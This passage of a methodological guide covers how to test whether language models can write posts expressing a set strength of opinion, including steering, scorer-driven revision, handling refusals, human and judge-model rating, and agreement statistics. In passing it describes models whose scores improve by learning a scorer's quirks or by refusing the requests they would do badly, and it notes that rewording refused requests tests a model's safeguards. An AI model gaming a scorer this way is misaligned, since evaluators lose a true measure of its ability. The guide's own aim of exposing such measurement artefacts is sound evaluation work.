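A steering coefficient also can't be interpreted by itself. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that the size of steering vectors differs by three orders of magnitude between models, so "α = 2" could have a slight effect on one model and an overwhelming effect on another. A report should therefore give the model, the layer, the size of the vector and the texts used to derive it. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which excludes models that outsiders can use only through a company's service.

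Masoudian and colleagues tried setting the steering coefficient from a numerical target, as a controller would need to. On stories, the three small models they steered missed the target by 0.54 to 0.56, no better than always writing a neutral sentence.

### Training and revising against a scorer

In the same study, fine-tuning the 2-billion-parameter Gemma with special markers that gave the sentiment of every sentence reduced its error on stories from 0.56 to 0.21. The error was 0.43 when Gemma was fine-tuned without the markers, and 0.30 for the prompted model sixty times its size.

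Part of that gain may come from the trained models learning how VADER scores text, since VADER both labelled their training sentences and scored the test output. The prompted models had no such training. The human evaluation didn't test this explanation, because raters compared two trained models with each other rather than trained output with prompted output. The training data was also lopsided, with only 0.3% of stories negative overall, and the trained models had their largest errors at strongly negative targets. A stance model trained mostly on supportive posts could easily have similar trouble writing opposing ones.

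Scoring and revision is circular in this way. Suppose a scorer's readings are typically off by 0.1, and a program keeps requesting new drafts until one scores the target of 0.70. The recorded error is zero, but the true error is still around 0.1. Only a second scorer that played no part in the revisions, preferably a panel of people, can measure the true error. The evaluator should also report the first draft's score and the number of drafts, because a system that needs fifteen drafts reaches the target more through repeated attempts than through control over its output.

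### What to hold fixed and report

Within a comparison, everything except the target should stay the same. At a minimum, a report needs to cover the following.

- **Model version.** Companies update models under the same name. Yang and colleagues give a dated version, gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18, which lets others repeat the test.
- **Length.** A reservation takes up space. If posts for 0.75 run to three sentences and posts for 1 to one, raters may be responding to length.
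- **Persona.** "You are a retired teacher" brings other opinions with it. If the test needs a persona, every target should have the same one.
- **Format.** A tweet, an essay and a speech have different conventions about conceding points.
- **Temperature.** This setting controls how randomly the model picks words, but other settings can override it. Zhang and colleagues list a temperature of 1 together with a second setting, top-p, at 0, which normally makes the model take the likeliest word every time.
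- **Outputs per target.** Three, the number that Yang and colleagues used, can reveal that a model is erratic but can't measure it well for any single target.

### Refusals

A model may decline to write some of the posts. Leaving those requests out of the average can make a worse model look better. In this invented example, an evaluator asks two models for 20 posts at each of five targets.

| Targets | Requests | Model A: posts | Model A: average error | Model B: posts | Model B: average error |
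|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 60 | 60 | 0.05 | 60 | 0.05 |
| 0 and 1 | 40 | 8 | 0.20 | 40 | 0.15 |
| All | 100 | 68 | 0.07 | 100 | 0.09 |

Model A has the lower overall error because it refused most of the requests it would have done badly. It is no more accurate than model B at the middle targets and less accurate at the extremes. Weighting the five targets equally gives an average error of 0.11 for model A and 0.09 for model B, which ranks them correctly but still doesn't show that 32 posts are missing. The number of refusals at each target should appear next to the error.

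Published averages don't always allow this check. Bas and Novak, for example, treated refusals as missing data. A prompted model might well refuse requests in their misaligned behaviour category, which includes deception. Steering scored 71.3 in that category, and prompting the same model scored 69.4. If the prompted model refused more often, the real gap was wider than 1.9 points. Yang and colleagues report that all 630 of their requests produced a response, so their averages don't have this problem.

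Evaluators need to decide how to handle partial refusals before the test starts. A model asked for full opposition may write a balanced overview instead, which should count as missing the target. It may also write the post but attach a disclaimer, so evaluators must also decide whether to show raters the disclaimer.

Refusals can depend on the developer's policy as well as the model's ability. Rules on political persuasion differ between companies and change over time, so an evaluator should read the current rules, confirm that the planned test complies with them, and record the date. If a model refuses more often on one side of a proposition, a controller using it could not produce both sides equally, which is itself a finding. Rewording a refused request until the model complies would test its safeguards instead, and the resulting posts should not be averaged with the others.

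## Scoring the position of a text

After a model writes its posts, a rater who doesn't know the target has to score the position each one expresses. A judge model, a language model that scores or compares texts, can rate thousands of posts in the time a person takes to rate fifty. But the test measures how posts come across to people, so human ratings have to come first, and a judge model is useful only to the extent that it agrees with them.

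### Reading blind

In a blind rating, the rater sees the proposition and the post but nothing that hints at the target. Even when the number is hidden, raters can guess the targets if the posts run from strongest to mildest, or if they know that a model wrote ten posts for each of five levels. The evaluator should therefore shuffle the posts, mix in some by human writers, and include a few twice to check whether raters score them the same both times. Raters should work alone until every score is in, because after a discussion their ratings may reflect only the opinion of whoever spoke first.

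The wording of the rating question also matters. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, raters judged whether "the author of this message" agreed with a statement, which invites guesses about the person. What people write is often a poor guide to what they think overall. In *The signal is the ceiling*, Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) had GPT-4.1 predict baseball fans' ratings of a game, from 0 to 10, from their written comments alone. Across about 10,000 surveys, the predictions were within one point of the fans' ratings 67% of the time. A more detailed prompt raised that to 69%, and switching to the newer GPT-5.2 lowered it to 67% again.

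The content of the comments mattered far more. Predictions came within one point for 83% to 86% of the plainly positive comments, but for only 42% to 44% of those that mentioned problems such as queues. Fans would complain about the parking and still rate the day highly, and their comments didn't show how little the parking had mattered to them.

A generated post has no human author whose opinion needs to be inferred, so an evaluator can avoid much of this problem by asking raters, "How strongly does this text support the proposition?" Raters still need whatever context a real reader would have, because a reply such as "Couldn't agree more" can express full support for the proposition or full opposition to it, depending on the post it answers.

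Sarcasm makes a text hard to score even when raters are asked a good question. Suppose a post reads "Sure, let's fine people who can't get the day off. That'll save democracy." Six of ten raters catch the sarcasm and score it 0.1, while the other four miss it and score it 0.9. The mean is 0.42, which suggests a nearly balanced post, although no rater read it that way. Raters should have a box to tick for sarcasm. The ratings from the four who missed it needn't be discarded as careless. If readers on a platform would split the same way, the post has no single position, and a controller with a target of 0.1 has missed it.

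### Measuring agreement

Raters can agree often by chance. Suppose two people sort posts into "for" and "against", each calls 80% of them "for", and they agree on 84%. If they had assigned the labels at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they filled:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.84 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.5$$

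Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On a scale with several levels, weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement, so choosing 0.75 when the other rater chose 1 lowers kappa less than choosing 0 would. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works for any number of raters, even when each rater scores only some of the posts, as is usual in a large test.

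High agreement doesn't show that raters measured the right thing. Two raters who both score vehemence instead of support can have a high kappa. A set of extreme posts will also produce high agreement, even if the raters score the middle of the scale poorly, because almost anyone can tell a post at 0 from a post at 1. The evaluator should therefore report agreement separately for the middle targets.

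### Whether raters' own opinions get in the way

Thurstone's sorting method assumes that people who disagree about an issue can still agree on what position a statement about it expresses. *The Influence of Individual Opinion on Construction of An Attitude Scale* (Hinckley, 1932) tested this assumption with 114 statements about the social position of Black Americans. The 850 participants, nearly all college students, sorted the statements into eleven piles. Hinckley then calculated each statement's scale value separately for white students prejudiced against Black people, white students sympathetic to them, and Black students.

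The values from the two white groups correlated at 0.98, and those from the prejudiced white students and the Black students at 0.935. Hinckley concluded that sorters' attitudes do not affect a carefully built scale.

Groups can still disagree when correlations are this high, because a correlation doesn't change if one group places every statement a little higher than another. The prejudiced students did see the statements as slightly more favourable to Black people than the sympathetic students did, by an average of 0.27 of a pile, or only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the differences had a standard deviation of 0.55 of a pile. If they were roughly normally distributed, the two groups' placements differed by more than a whole pile, or 0.09, for about one statement in ten.

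A more serious problem is that the results may leave out the people with the strongest views. Hinckley discarded anyone who put 30 or more statements in one pile, assuming that they had been careless, and noted that this bunching was especially common among the Black students. But people with strong views may bunch statements deliberately. Someone who regards anything short of full equality as an insult has good reason to put many statements at the hostile end. At one college, about half the class resented the exercise so much that they refused to sort. The students who agreed sorted much like everyone else, but those who refused may have had the strongest feelings.

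Sherif's *Some Needed Concepts in the Study of Social Attitudes* describes his research with Carl Hovland, published in 1952 and 1953, that tested this explanation. They gave Hinckley's 114 statements to 300 students, about a third of them Black. In one session, students sorted the statements into eleven piles, and in another they chose the number of piles themselves. Students with strong views bunched statements at the two ends, mostly at the end opposite their own position. Students with moderate views spread the statements more evenly.

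Carelessness is a poor explanation for this pattern. The students who bunched statements when they had eleven piles were the same ones who used only three or four when they could choose the number, and they hadn't known there would be a second session.

The statements that shifted were mostly neutral, while those that sharply defined a position stayed in place. This helps reconcile the two results, because groups can agree closely on the order of clear statements and still disagree about the middle. It is a problem for testing opinion targets, because a gradual strategy depends on mild posts, and those are the most likely to shift.

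### Who should be on the panel

Suppose committed supporters of compulsory voting rate a balanced post about it 0.35 and committed opponents rate it 0.65, each group seeing it as closer to the other side. A panel with five of each gives a mean of 0.5. A panel of nine supporters and one opponent gives 0.38. An evaluator would wrongly conclude from the second panel that the model leans against compulsory voting, and adding more supporters would make that wrong result look more precise.

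A panel should therefore include supporters, opponents and people without strong views, in numbers the evaluator fixes in advance. Raters should state their own positions after they rate the texts, so that the question doesn't put them in a partisan mood. The report should give each group's median as well as the overall figure. A difference of 0.3 between supporters and opponents on posts written for a target of 0.5 would matter, because a controller's audience contains both.

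Bunched scores alone shouldn't disqualify a rater. Repeated posts and a few texts with an obvious position are better for detecting inattentive raters.

Where raters live also affects how they score a text. Hinckley warned that people with the same attitude may apply different standards, since a gesture that seems remarkable in one community may be ordinary in another. For example, a proposal to fine non-voters may look drastic to an American but routine to an Australian, whose country already does this. Raters should therefore come from the population whose reading of the text matters.

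The researchers themselves are the least suitable raters because they know the targets, or can often guess them, and have a stake in the result.

Averaging ten raters' scores for each post removes much of the error from random disagreement. If individual scores for a post have a standard deviation of 0.15, the mean of ten has a standard error of about 0.05. Reducing that to 0.025 takes 36 raters. Adding raters does not reduce an error that the whole panel shares.

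### Comparing two texts at a time

In a pairwise comparison, a rater only chooses which of two posts is more supportive. This may be easy even for a rater who can't decide whether a post belongs at 0.7 or 0.8. The method also removes differences in how raters use numbers, because a rater who never scores above 0.8 and one who often gives 1s can still choose the same post.

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, converts these choices into positions on a line. It gives each text *i* a score *z<sub>i</sub>* and assumes that the probability of readers choosing text *i* over text *j* is

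$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_i} + e^{z_j}}$$

Two texts with equal scores each win half the time. A text wins 73% of the time when its score is one point higher, and 88% when it is two points higher. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

Suppose a model writes three posts about compulsory voting, for targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and 35 readers compare each pair.

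| Comparison | Readers who find the first post more supportive | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Post for 0.75 against post for 0.5 | 28 of 35 | 4 to 1 |
| Post for 1 against post for 0.75 | 21 of 35 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Post for 1 against post for 0.5 | 30 of 35 | 6 to 1 |

The difference between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds. If the post for 0.5 is set to 0, the post for 0.75 scores ln 4, or 1.39. The post for 1 scores ln 1.5, or 0.41, more than that, which brings it to 1.79. The third row is a check, since a gap of 1.79 implies odds of 6 to 1, which matches the readers' choices. Real choices are rarely this consistent, so software finds the scores that fit them best.

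The targets were evenly spaced and the posts scored in the right order, but the gap between the two highest scores is less than a third of the gap between the two lowest. The model barely distinguished support with a reservation from support without one.

These scores have no zero point. Adding 5 to all three would leave every probability unchanged, so the comparisons alone can't show whether the lowest post is neutral, mildly supportive or opposed. Sherif makes the related objection that forced choices in attitude research reveal how finely people discriminate but hide where they stop accepting positions and start rejecting them.

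The remedy is to include reference texts that a panel has already rated directly. If the panel had put the first post at 0.5 and the third at 1, the middle post would fall at 0.5 + 0.5 × (1.39 / 1.79), or 0.89, well above its target of 0.75. This calculation assumes that equal gaps in *z* are equal gaps in support, but *z* measures how reliably readers can tell two texts apart. If all 35 readers choose the same post, the odds become infinite and the choices don't show how far apart the two posts are. Comparisons are most informative between texts that are fairly close.

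The number of pairs also grows quickly. Janda, in *Scaling Techniques in Social Research*, gives the formula *k*(*k* − 1)/2 for *k* items, so 25 posts make 300 pairs and 100 posts make 4,950. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't need every pair, as long as the comparisons link all the texts together.

### Asking a judge model for a number

Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, compared several ways of scoring texts automatically. They used three collections from political science:

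- **Immigration fear:** 334 answers to a survey question about immigration in the United States, ordered by how much fear or worry they express.
- **Advertisement negativity:** 935 campaign advertisements from the 2008 US Senate elections, ordered by how negative they are about the candidates they mention.
- **Grandstanding:** 3,499 short statements from congressional committee hearings, ordered by how far the speaker is sending a political message as opposed to seeking information.

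People had already compared thousands of pairs from each collection, including 9,489 pairs of advertisements, about 2% of the possible advertisement pairs. Licht and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to these choices and used the resulting scores as the reference. The three qualities each run from a little to a lot, whereas stance runs from one side to the other, so the error figures are only a rough guide to how accurate a stance scorer would be.

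The simplest method is to ask a model to score the text from 1 to 9. The models' scores showed heaping, meaning that they clustered on a few numbers instead of using the whole scale. Llama 3.3 70B gave most of the advertisements a 1 or an 8. In the immigration collection, the reference scores were symmetric around the middle of the scale, but no model's scores were. The models also often disagreed with one another, even within the same family.

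On a scale from 0 to 100, models tend to choose multiples of 5 or 10, so a finer scale doesn't eliminate heaping. Training data may partly explain this tendency. In one large collection of training text, "25 percent" appears about five million times, compared with about one million for 24 or 26 percent.

Heaping can make a writer look less accurate or more accurate than it is. Suppose a judge gives an 8, which is 0.875 on a scale from 0 to 1, to anything clearly supportive. Posts written for 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 then all get the same score, and the writer appears unable to distinguish those targets. If a judge usually scores mild support as 0.7, and the test has a target of 0.7, many posts will appear to hit it exactly. A histogram of the judge's raw scores reveals both problems and takes a minute to make.

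### Using the probabilities behind the number

Asking a judge model for a single score keeps its most likely answer and throws away the probabilities it gave to the other numbers. A probability-weighted score uses them all:

$$s = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{9} k\,P(k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{9} P(k)}$$

*P*(*k*) is the probability that the model answers with the number *k*. The division corrects for probability assigned to answers outside the scale, such as words.

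Suppose a judge model rates a post on a scale of 1 to 9 and gives a probability of 10% to 6, 50% to 7, 30% to 8, 5% to 9 and the remaining 5% to words. The sum of the ratings weighted by their probabilities is 0.6 + 3.5 + 2.4 + 0.45, or 6.95. Dividing by 0.95, the total probability given to numbers, produces a score of 7.32. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 8 converts this to 0.79 on a scale of 0 to 1.

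For a second post, the judge assigns 30% probability to 6, 50% to 7 and 15% to 8, with the other 5% again going to words. The weighted score is 6.84, or 0.73. A direct request would probably return 7 for both posts, or 0.75. The weighted scores show that the judge rated the first post as more supportive.

The method fails when a model puts nearly all its probability on one number, because there is then almost nothing to average. This happened with Llama 3.3 70B, whose weighted scores for the advertisements were still bunched together. Without example texts in the prompt, Llama ranked the advertisements nearly as well as Qwen 2.5 72B did, with a correlation with the reference order of 0.89, against 0.91 for Qwen. But its typical error was 0.29, against 0.13 for Qwen, a difference that the correlations alone would not have revealed.

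Weighting also requires access to the probabilities, and companies that offer models only through a service often reveal few or none. When Licht and colleagues tried GPT-4o, at least one of the nine scores was usually missing from the 20 most likely answers the service returned. They also cite research showing that letting a judge reason step by step before answering can concentrate the probabilities on one number. An evaluator may therefore have to choose between letting the judge explain its scores and getting probabilities that are worth averaging.

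### Comparisons and fine-tuning

Licht and colleagues also had the models compare texts in pairs, and they fine-tuned smaller models on the human choices. These smaller models learn to score each text so that the difference between two scores predicts which text people chose, following the Bradley–Terry formula. They can then score a new text without comparing it to another.

The table shows the rank correlation with the reference scores, where 1 means the order matches perfectly, followed by the root mean squared error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses. The first two rows are for Qwen 2.5 72B with five example texts in the prompt. The others are for DeBERTa, a much smaller model.

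| Method | Immigration fear | Advertisement negativity | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 0.84, error 0.16 | 0.87, error 0.19 | 0.56, error 0.19 |
| Probability-weighted score | 0.87, error 0.20 | 0.92, error 0.17 | 0.66, error 0.29 |
| Fine-tuning on 1,000 pairs | 0.83, error 0.23 | 0.88, error 0.20 | 0.70, error 0.21 |
| Fine-tuning on all training pairs | 0.91, error 0.18 | 0.91, error 0.19 | 0.78, error 0.16 |

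Pairwise comparison beat asking for a number directly, but probability-weighted scores with examples ranked the texts as well or better with much less computation. Licht and colleagues therefore recommend weighted scores over pairwise prompting. Their advice is less clear-cut for testing opinion targets, where distance matters as well as order. On two of the three collections, Qwen's pairwise scores had a smaller error than the weighted scores, by a wide margin for grandstanding. The comparison may favour the pairwise scores somewhat, because they and the reference scores come from the same Bradley–Terry formula and could share its spacing.

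Whether about 1,000 pairs are enough for fine-tuning also depends on the collection. With 1,000 pairs, DeBERTa ranked the grandstanding statements better than any prompted model, but it did worse than the best prompted models on the other two collections. With 2,000 pairs, it also outperformed them on immigration. A small panel could perhaps make 1,000 comparisons in a few days, so fine-tuning is realistic for a test that will score many thousands of posts on one proposition.

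Adding five examples to the prompt requires even fewer resources and can help a lot, especially with small models. It raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's correlation on immigration fear from 0.63 to 0.81.

The layout of a pairwise prompt can sway the model's choice, so results need to be averaged over several layouts. In one example, Licht and colleagues showed a model the same two texts in four layouts, changing which text came first and which was labeled "1". Its probability of choosing one particular text was 0.996, 0.30, 0.80 and 0.65. The average of 0.69 is a reasonable estimate, but with only the first layout the model would have looked almost certain.

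Human choices are also an imperfect reference. Licht and colleagues had four people judge again 60 pairs of immigration answers that Qwen's scores and the human reference ranked in opposite orders. The judges, two of whom co-authored the study, did not know which ranking was which. Their agreement was modest (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41), but their combined verdict favoured the model's ranking in all but one of the pairs that were not tied. The original data had only one person's choice for each comparison, so some of the model's apparent error is probably noise in the reference.

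### A classifier's confidence is not strength of support

Many ready-made stance tools are classifiers, which sort texts into "in favour", "against" and sometimes "neutral", and report a probability for each label. The probability of "in favour" measures how likely that label is, not how strongly the text supports the position, even though it lies between 0 and 1 and rises when a text is more clearly supportive.

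A stance classifier's probability measures confidence in the label, not the strength of the opinion. "On balance, I'm slightly in favour of compulsory voting" clearly expresses mild support, so a good classifier should give the label "in favour" a probability of about 0.98. "Democracy is a team sport, and nobody gets to sit on the bench" is a much stronger endorsement, but it never mentions compulsion, so the classifier might give the same label only 0.65. Used as stance scores, these probabilities would rank the milder post as more supportive.

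A probability of 0.5 is just as hard to interpret, because it could come from a balanced post, a sarcastic one, or one in a dialect that the classifier handles badly. Averaging several classifiers doesn't help, because they all predict which side a text is on.

In a probability-weighted score, the levels from 1 to 9 represent the strength of the position, and the probabilities only determine how much each level counts. A judge that assigns half its probability to 1 and half to 9 produces the same score as one that is certain of 5. An evaluator can detect such splits by recording the spread of the probabilities along with the score.

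The simplest way to test a scorer is to give it texts that all clearly take the same side but differ in strength. If it gives all of them about 0.97, it measures only which side each text takes.

### Checking a judge against people

In one of the larger recent checks, *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) studied whether groups of AI agents lose their diversity of opinion when they discuss abortion, climate policy, immigration and elections. Three models, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, wrote the agents' messages, and a fourth, Gemma 2 9B, scored them on seven levels from "strongly against" to "strongly for". For each message, Gemma had to quote the phrase that showed the position and its strength, then choose a label. It received the topic, a description of the two ends of the scale and the text, but not the position assigned to the agent.

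One of the researchers then labelled 1,473 of the messages by hand. The model's label matched the researcher's for 61.8% of them and was within one step for 92.5%, with a weighted kappa of 0.78. This agreement is close to that between two people using the five-level scale in *Clash of Languages*, although the texts and scales differ. Because only one person labelled the messages, we don't know how often two people would have agreed on them, so it is hard to say how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the model's errors.

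In 391 of the 562 disagreements, the model's label was more extreme than the researcher's. This tendency is more worrying than the number of errors. Errors towards one end of the scale mostly cancelled errors towards the other, so the average signed error was close to zero.

A judge that exaggerates how far posts are from the midpoint can hide compression. Suppose a writer gets targets of 0.25 and 0.75, and people would place its posts at 0.3 and 0.7. A judge that stretches every distance from the midpoint by a quarter would score the posts at 0.25 and 0.75, so the writer would appear to hit both targets exactly. An evaluator can detect this by plotting the judge's scores against the human ones and checking whether the slope is above 1.

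Overall figures also obscure differences between models and topics. Fadel and colleagues' scorer did worst on Qwen's messages and on abortion, where its scores leaned towards "against" by 0.13 and 0.11 respectively, on a scale from −1 to 1. The choice of measure affected at least one conclusion. Fully connected groups ended with significantly less diversity than small-world networks when measured by the scorer (*p* = 0.022), but not when measured by the agents' self-declared positions (*p* = 0.11).

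### Keeping the judge independent

If the same model writes and scores the posts, it can make the same mistake in both steps. Suppose a model rates "I can see the case for it" as 0.7 support, while most readers would rate it 0.55. When the target is 0.7, the model will write that phrase and then score it 0.7. The measured error will be zero, which shows only that the model's writing and scoring are consistent with each other.

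Fadel and colleagues were right to take their scorer from a different model family, but this is only a partial safeguard. They cite a study of more than 350 language models in which models chose the same wrong answer far more often than chance would predict, and this overlap was greatest among the most accurate models. A jury of three judge models may therefore be worth much less than three independent opinions. Judges can also disagree considerably. Hong and colleagues describe a 2025 re-analysis of fourteen published studies in which agreement between pairs of language models (alpha) ranged from 0.16 to 0.69, and switching models sometimes changed whether a result was statistically significant.

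Running two judges from different developers is an easy way to detect scoring errors, since at least one judge is wrong whenever they disagree. The evaluator still needs the human panel when they agree, because both could be wrong.

A judge that sees the target is worse than one related to the generator. If asked "Does this post express support at 0.7?", it is inclined to say yes. Targets can also leak through file names, the persona in the original request, or a conversation in which the judge scores posts in order of their targets. The evaluator should give the judge each post in a new conversation containing only the proposition, the scale and the text. If a leak is suspected, the evaluator can attach false targets to some posts and have the judge score them again. If the judge cannot see the targets, its scores will stay the same.

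### Separating the writer's bias from the judge's

Suppose posts written to a target of 0.5 receive an average score of 0.6. The writer may lean towards support, or the judge may score everything 0.1 too high. The scores alone can't show which explanation is right, however many posts there are.

*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* reports simulations in which agents drifted towards an opinion that varied with the model and the topic. Adding this pull to the equations that predict the average opinion reduced their error by up to 88%. The pull suggests that the models have built-in biases, but the researchers acknowledge that it may partly reflect properties of the automatic scorer used to measure the opinions.

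That scorer converts each message into a list of numbers and does the same for two reference sentences, one that supports the proposition and one that denies it. The score is the message's similarity to the supporting sentence minus its similarity to the denying one. Rewording the reference sentences mostly preserved the order of the messages but changed the scale of the scores. The scorer can therefore show which of two messages is more supportive, but a score of 0.4 has no fixed meaning until someone calibrates the scale.

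The researchers checked the scorer against their own five-point ratings of 100 messages about whether human activities cause climate change. The scores correlated moderately with their ratings. The scorer was good at recognizing messages that strongly agreed but noisier on sceptical ones, which is a good reason to suspect that some of the apparent bias comes from the scorer. All 100 messages came from one model, Llama 3.1, whereas the study used the scorer on three topics and three models, so the check provides little evidence of how well the scorer works on vaccines or gun control.

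Human-written texts of known position can separate the judge's bias from the writer's. A balanced panel should place these texts blind, since even a campaigner's article may concede more than its author intended. Suppose the panel places three groups of human-written posts at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the judge scores them 0.35, 0.6 and 0.85. The judge is adding 0.1. If generated posts with a target of 0.5 also score 0.6, they are probably on target, and the error comes from the judge rather than the writer.

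If the judge instead scores the human-written posts correctly, the writer is the most likely source of the error. But the judge might also score generated text differently, perhaps because it treats a smooth, polite style as agreement. It could likewise treat anger in human posts as disagreement. Hong and colleagues argue that models learn from online reviews to associate negative wording with low ratings. A judge that does this would give too low a score to a post that supports compulsory voting but mostly complains about low turnout.

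The panel should therefore also rate a sample of the generated posts, with equal numbers from every target, topic and writer. A random sample can leave some positions with almost no posts, especially if the writer avoids one side. If the judge has a consistent bias, the evaluator can estimate a correction from half of the human-rated posts and test it on the other half. If the bias changes from topic to topic, a single correction won't work, and people will have to score more posts.

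## Turning the scores into a verdict

After scoring the posts, the evaluator must say how well the measured stances match the targets. A correlation, the obvious summary, can reach 0.99 for a model that misses four of its five targets, and 0.95 for one that can write only three kinds of post.

Suppose three models write posts about compulsory voting for the same five targets. The first compresses the scale. The second has only three positions (against, neutral and in favour), and the third ignores the target and always writes a neutral post. A balanced panel scores many posts per target, with these averages:

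| Target | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed writer | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Three-position writer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Neutral writer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The usual statistics for these averages are:

| Statistic | Compressed writer | Three-position writer | Neutral writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 1 | 0.949 | undefined |
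| Pearson correlation | 0.994 | 0.949 | undefined |
| Slope | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Intercept | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Mean signed error | +0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

### Correlations

Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, measures only whether the scores follow the same order as the targets, so it suits scores that are only ordinal. But posts scoring 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 would get a perfect correlation of 1 if they were in the right order, even if their targets were much further apart.

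Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) used this measure in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*. They asked models for texts at five levels of qualities such as humour, had GPT-4.1 compare the texts in pairs, and correlated the resulting order with the intended one. Gemma 3 12B averaged 0.95 for humour in written arguments. With five texts, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.90, so a model could average 0.95 if half its sets were in the right order and the rest each had one such swap. The figure doesn't show whether the funniest text was much funnier than the least funny one.

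Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and points on any rising line correlate perfectly. *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1986) gives the example of skinfold calipers, which pinch a double layer of fat, so their readings are always twice the thickness of a single layer but correlate perfectly with it. The paper also compares two meters that measure how fast people can breathe out. Their readings correlated at 0.94, but one meter could read nearly 80 litres per minute above or below the other, which is too much for clinical use.

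Correlation also depends on the range of targets. Suppose a model is right on average at every target, but its individual posts scatter around the target with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the targets cover the whole scale evenly, the correlation is 0.945. If they cover only 0.5 to 1, it drops to 0.82, although the model is just as accurate. Correlations therefore aren't comparable between studies with different targets.

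### Slope, intercept and error

The best-fitting line for the compressed writer is

$$\text{measured stance} = 0.17 + 0.72 \times \text{target}$$

The slope of 0.72 means that raising the target by 0.25 raises the score by 0.18 on average. Because the slope is an average, it doesn't show how the score changes between particular targets. For example, the three-position writer has a nearly ideal slope of 0.96, even though moving its target from 0 to 0.25 has no effect.

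The intercept is the score that the line predicts for a target of 0. Most of the 0.17 comes from compression rather than a lean towards support, since a model with the same slope and no lean would have an intercept of 0.14. Mean signed error is a better measure of directional bias, and for the compressed writer it is only +0.03. But opposite errors cancel in the mean, which is why the neutral writer gets a perfect 0.

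Mean absolute error drops the signs before averaging, so misses in opposite directions don't cancel. It still needs a baseline, and the baseline depends on the targets. The compressed writer's error of 0.09 looks good beside the neutral writer's 0.30, but the neutral writer's error falls to 0.17 if the test uses only 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Mean absolute error also doesn't show how the misses are distributed. A model that hit four targets exactly and missed the fifth by 0.45 would have the same 0.09 as the compressed writer, but its root mean squared error would be 0.20, compared with 0.11 for the compressed writer.

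A test of opinion targets can reasonably use a fitted line, as well as a plot of the errors against the targets. Bland and Altman advise against using regression lines to compare two instruments when neither is known to be right, but this test is closer to what they call calibration, because the evaluator sets the target and knows it exactly.

Some researchers would prefer a single overall score. The best-known candidate is Lin's concordance coefficient, which Vallejos (2026), in *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables*, describes as the Pearson correlation multiplied by a penalty for departing from the line of perfect agreement. It is 0.94 for the compressed writer and 0.95 for the three-position writer, so the model that can't express mild support at all scores higher.

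This is the wrong way round for a controller, because compression is fairly easy to correct. The compressed writer's averages all lie within 0.04 of its fitted line, so a program that needs a post at 0.45 can request 0.39. This correction should be tested on new posts, and it can't produce averages below 0.15 or above 0.85. But no requested number will make the three-position writer produce a post at 0.3.

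### How few positions can produce a high correlation

The three-position writer's correlation follows from a general formula, which also gives the 0.995 mentioned earlier for ten equal bins. Suppose the target *T* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A writer divides the scale into *k* equal bins and always produces a post at *M*, the exact middle of the bin containing *T*.

The variance of *T* is 1/12. Within a band, the gap between *T* and *M* is spread evenly over a width of 1/*k*, so its variance is 1/(12*k*²). The gap is unrelated to *M*, which means that the two variances add up to the variance of *T*:

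$$\mathrm{Var}(M) = \frac{1}{12}\left(1 - \frac{1}{k^2}\right)$$

For the same reason, the covariance of *T* and *M* is just the variance of *M*. The correlation is therefore

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(M)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(T)\,\mathrm{Var}(M)}} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(M)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{1}{k^2}}$$

| Positions the writer can express | Correlation with the target |
|---|---|
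| 2 | 0.866 |
| 3 | 0.943 |
| 4 | 0.968 |
| 5 | 0.980 |
| 7 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.995 |

*Scale Coarseness*, an online guide for researchers who use rating scales, gives the same values from a table Peters and Van Voorhis published in 1940. Stretching or shifting the positions, for example to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, doesn't change the correlation. The example gives 0.949 rather than 0.943 because it uses five separate targets instead of a continuous range.

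A model that can write only "for" or "against" can thus reach a correlation of 0.87, which many readers would call strong. The model described earlier, which is right on average at every target but has a scatter of 0.10, gets 0.945. A perfectly consistent model with only three positions gets almost the same correlation, although, unlike the earlier model, it can't write a post meant for 0.6.

The coarseness may also come from the scoring. Aguinis, Pierce and Culpepper (2009), in *Scale Coarseness as a Methodological Artifact*, point out that someone whose true answer is 4.4 has to choose 4 on a five-point scale, and will do so on every similar question, so averaging more answers doesn't remove the error. Similarly, a judge that uses only three numbers would give even a perfect writer a correlation of 0.943.

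### Testing resolution

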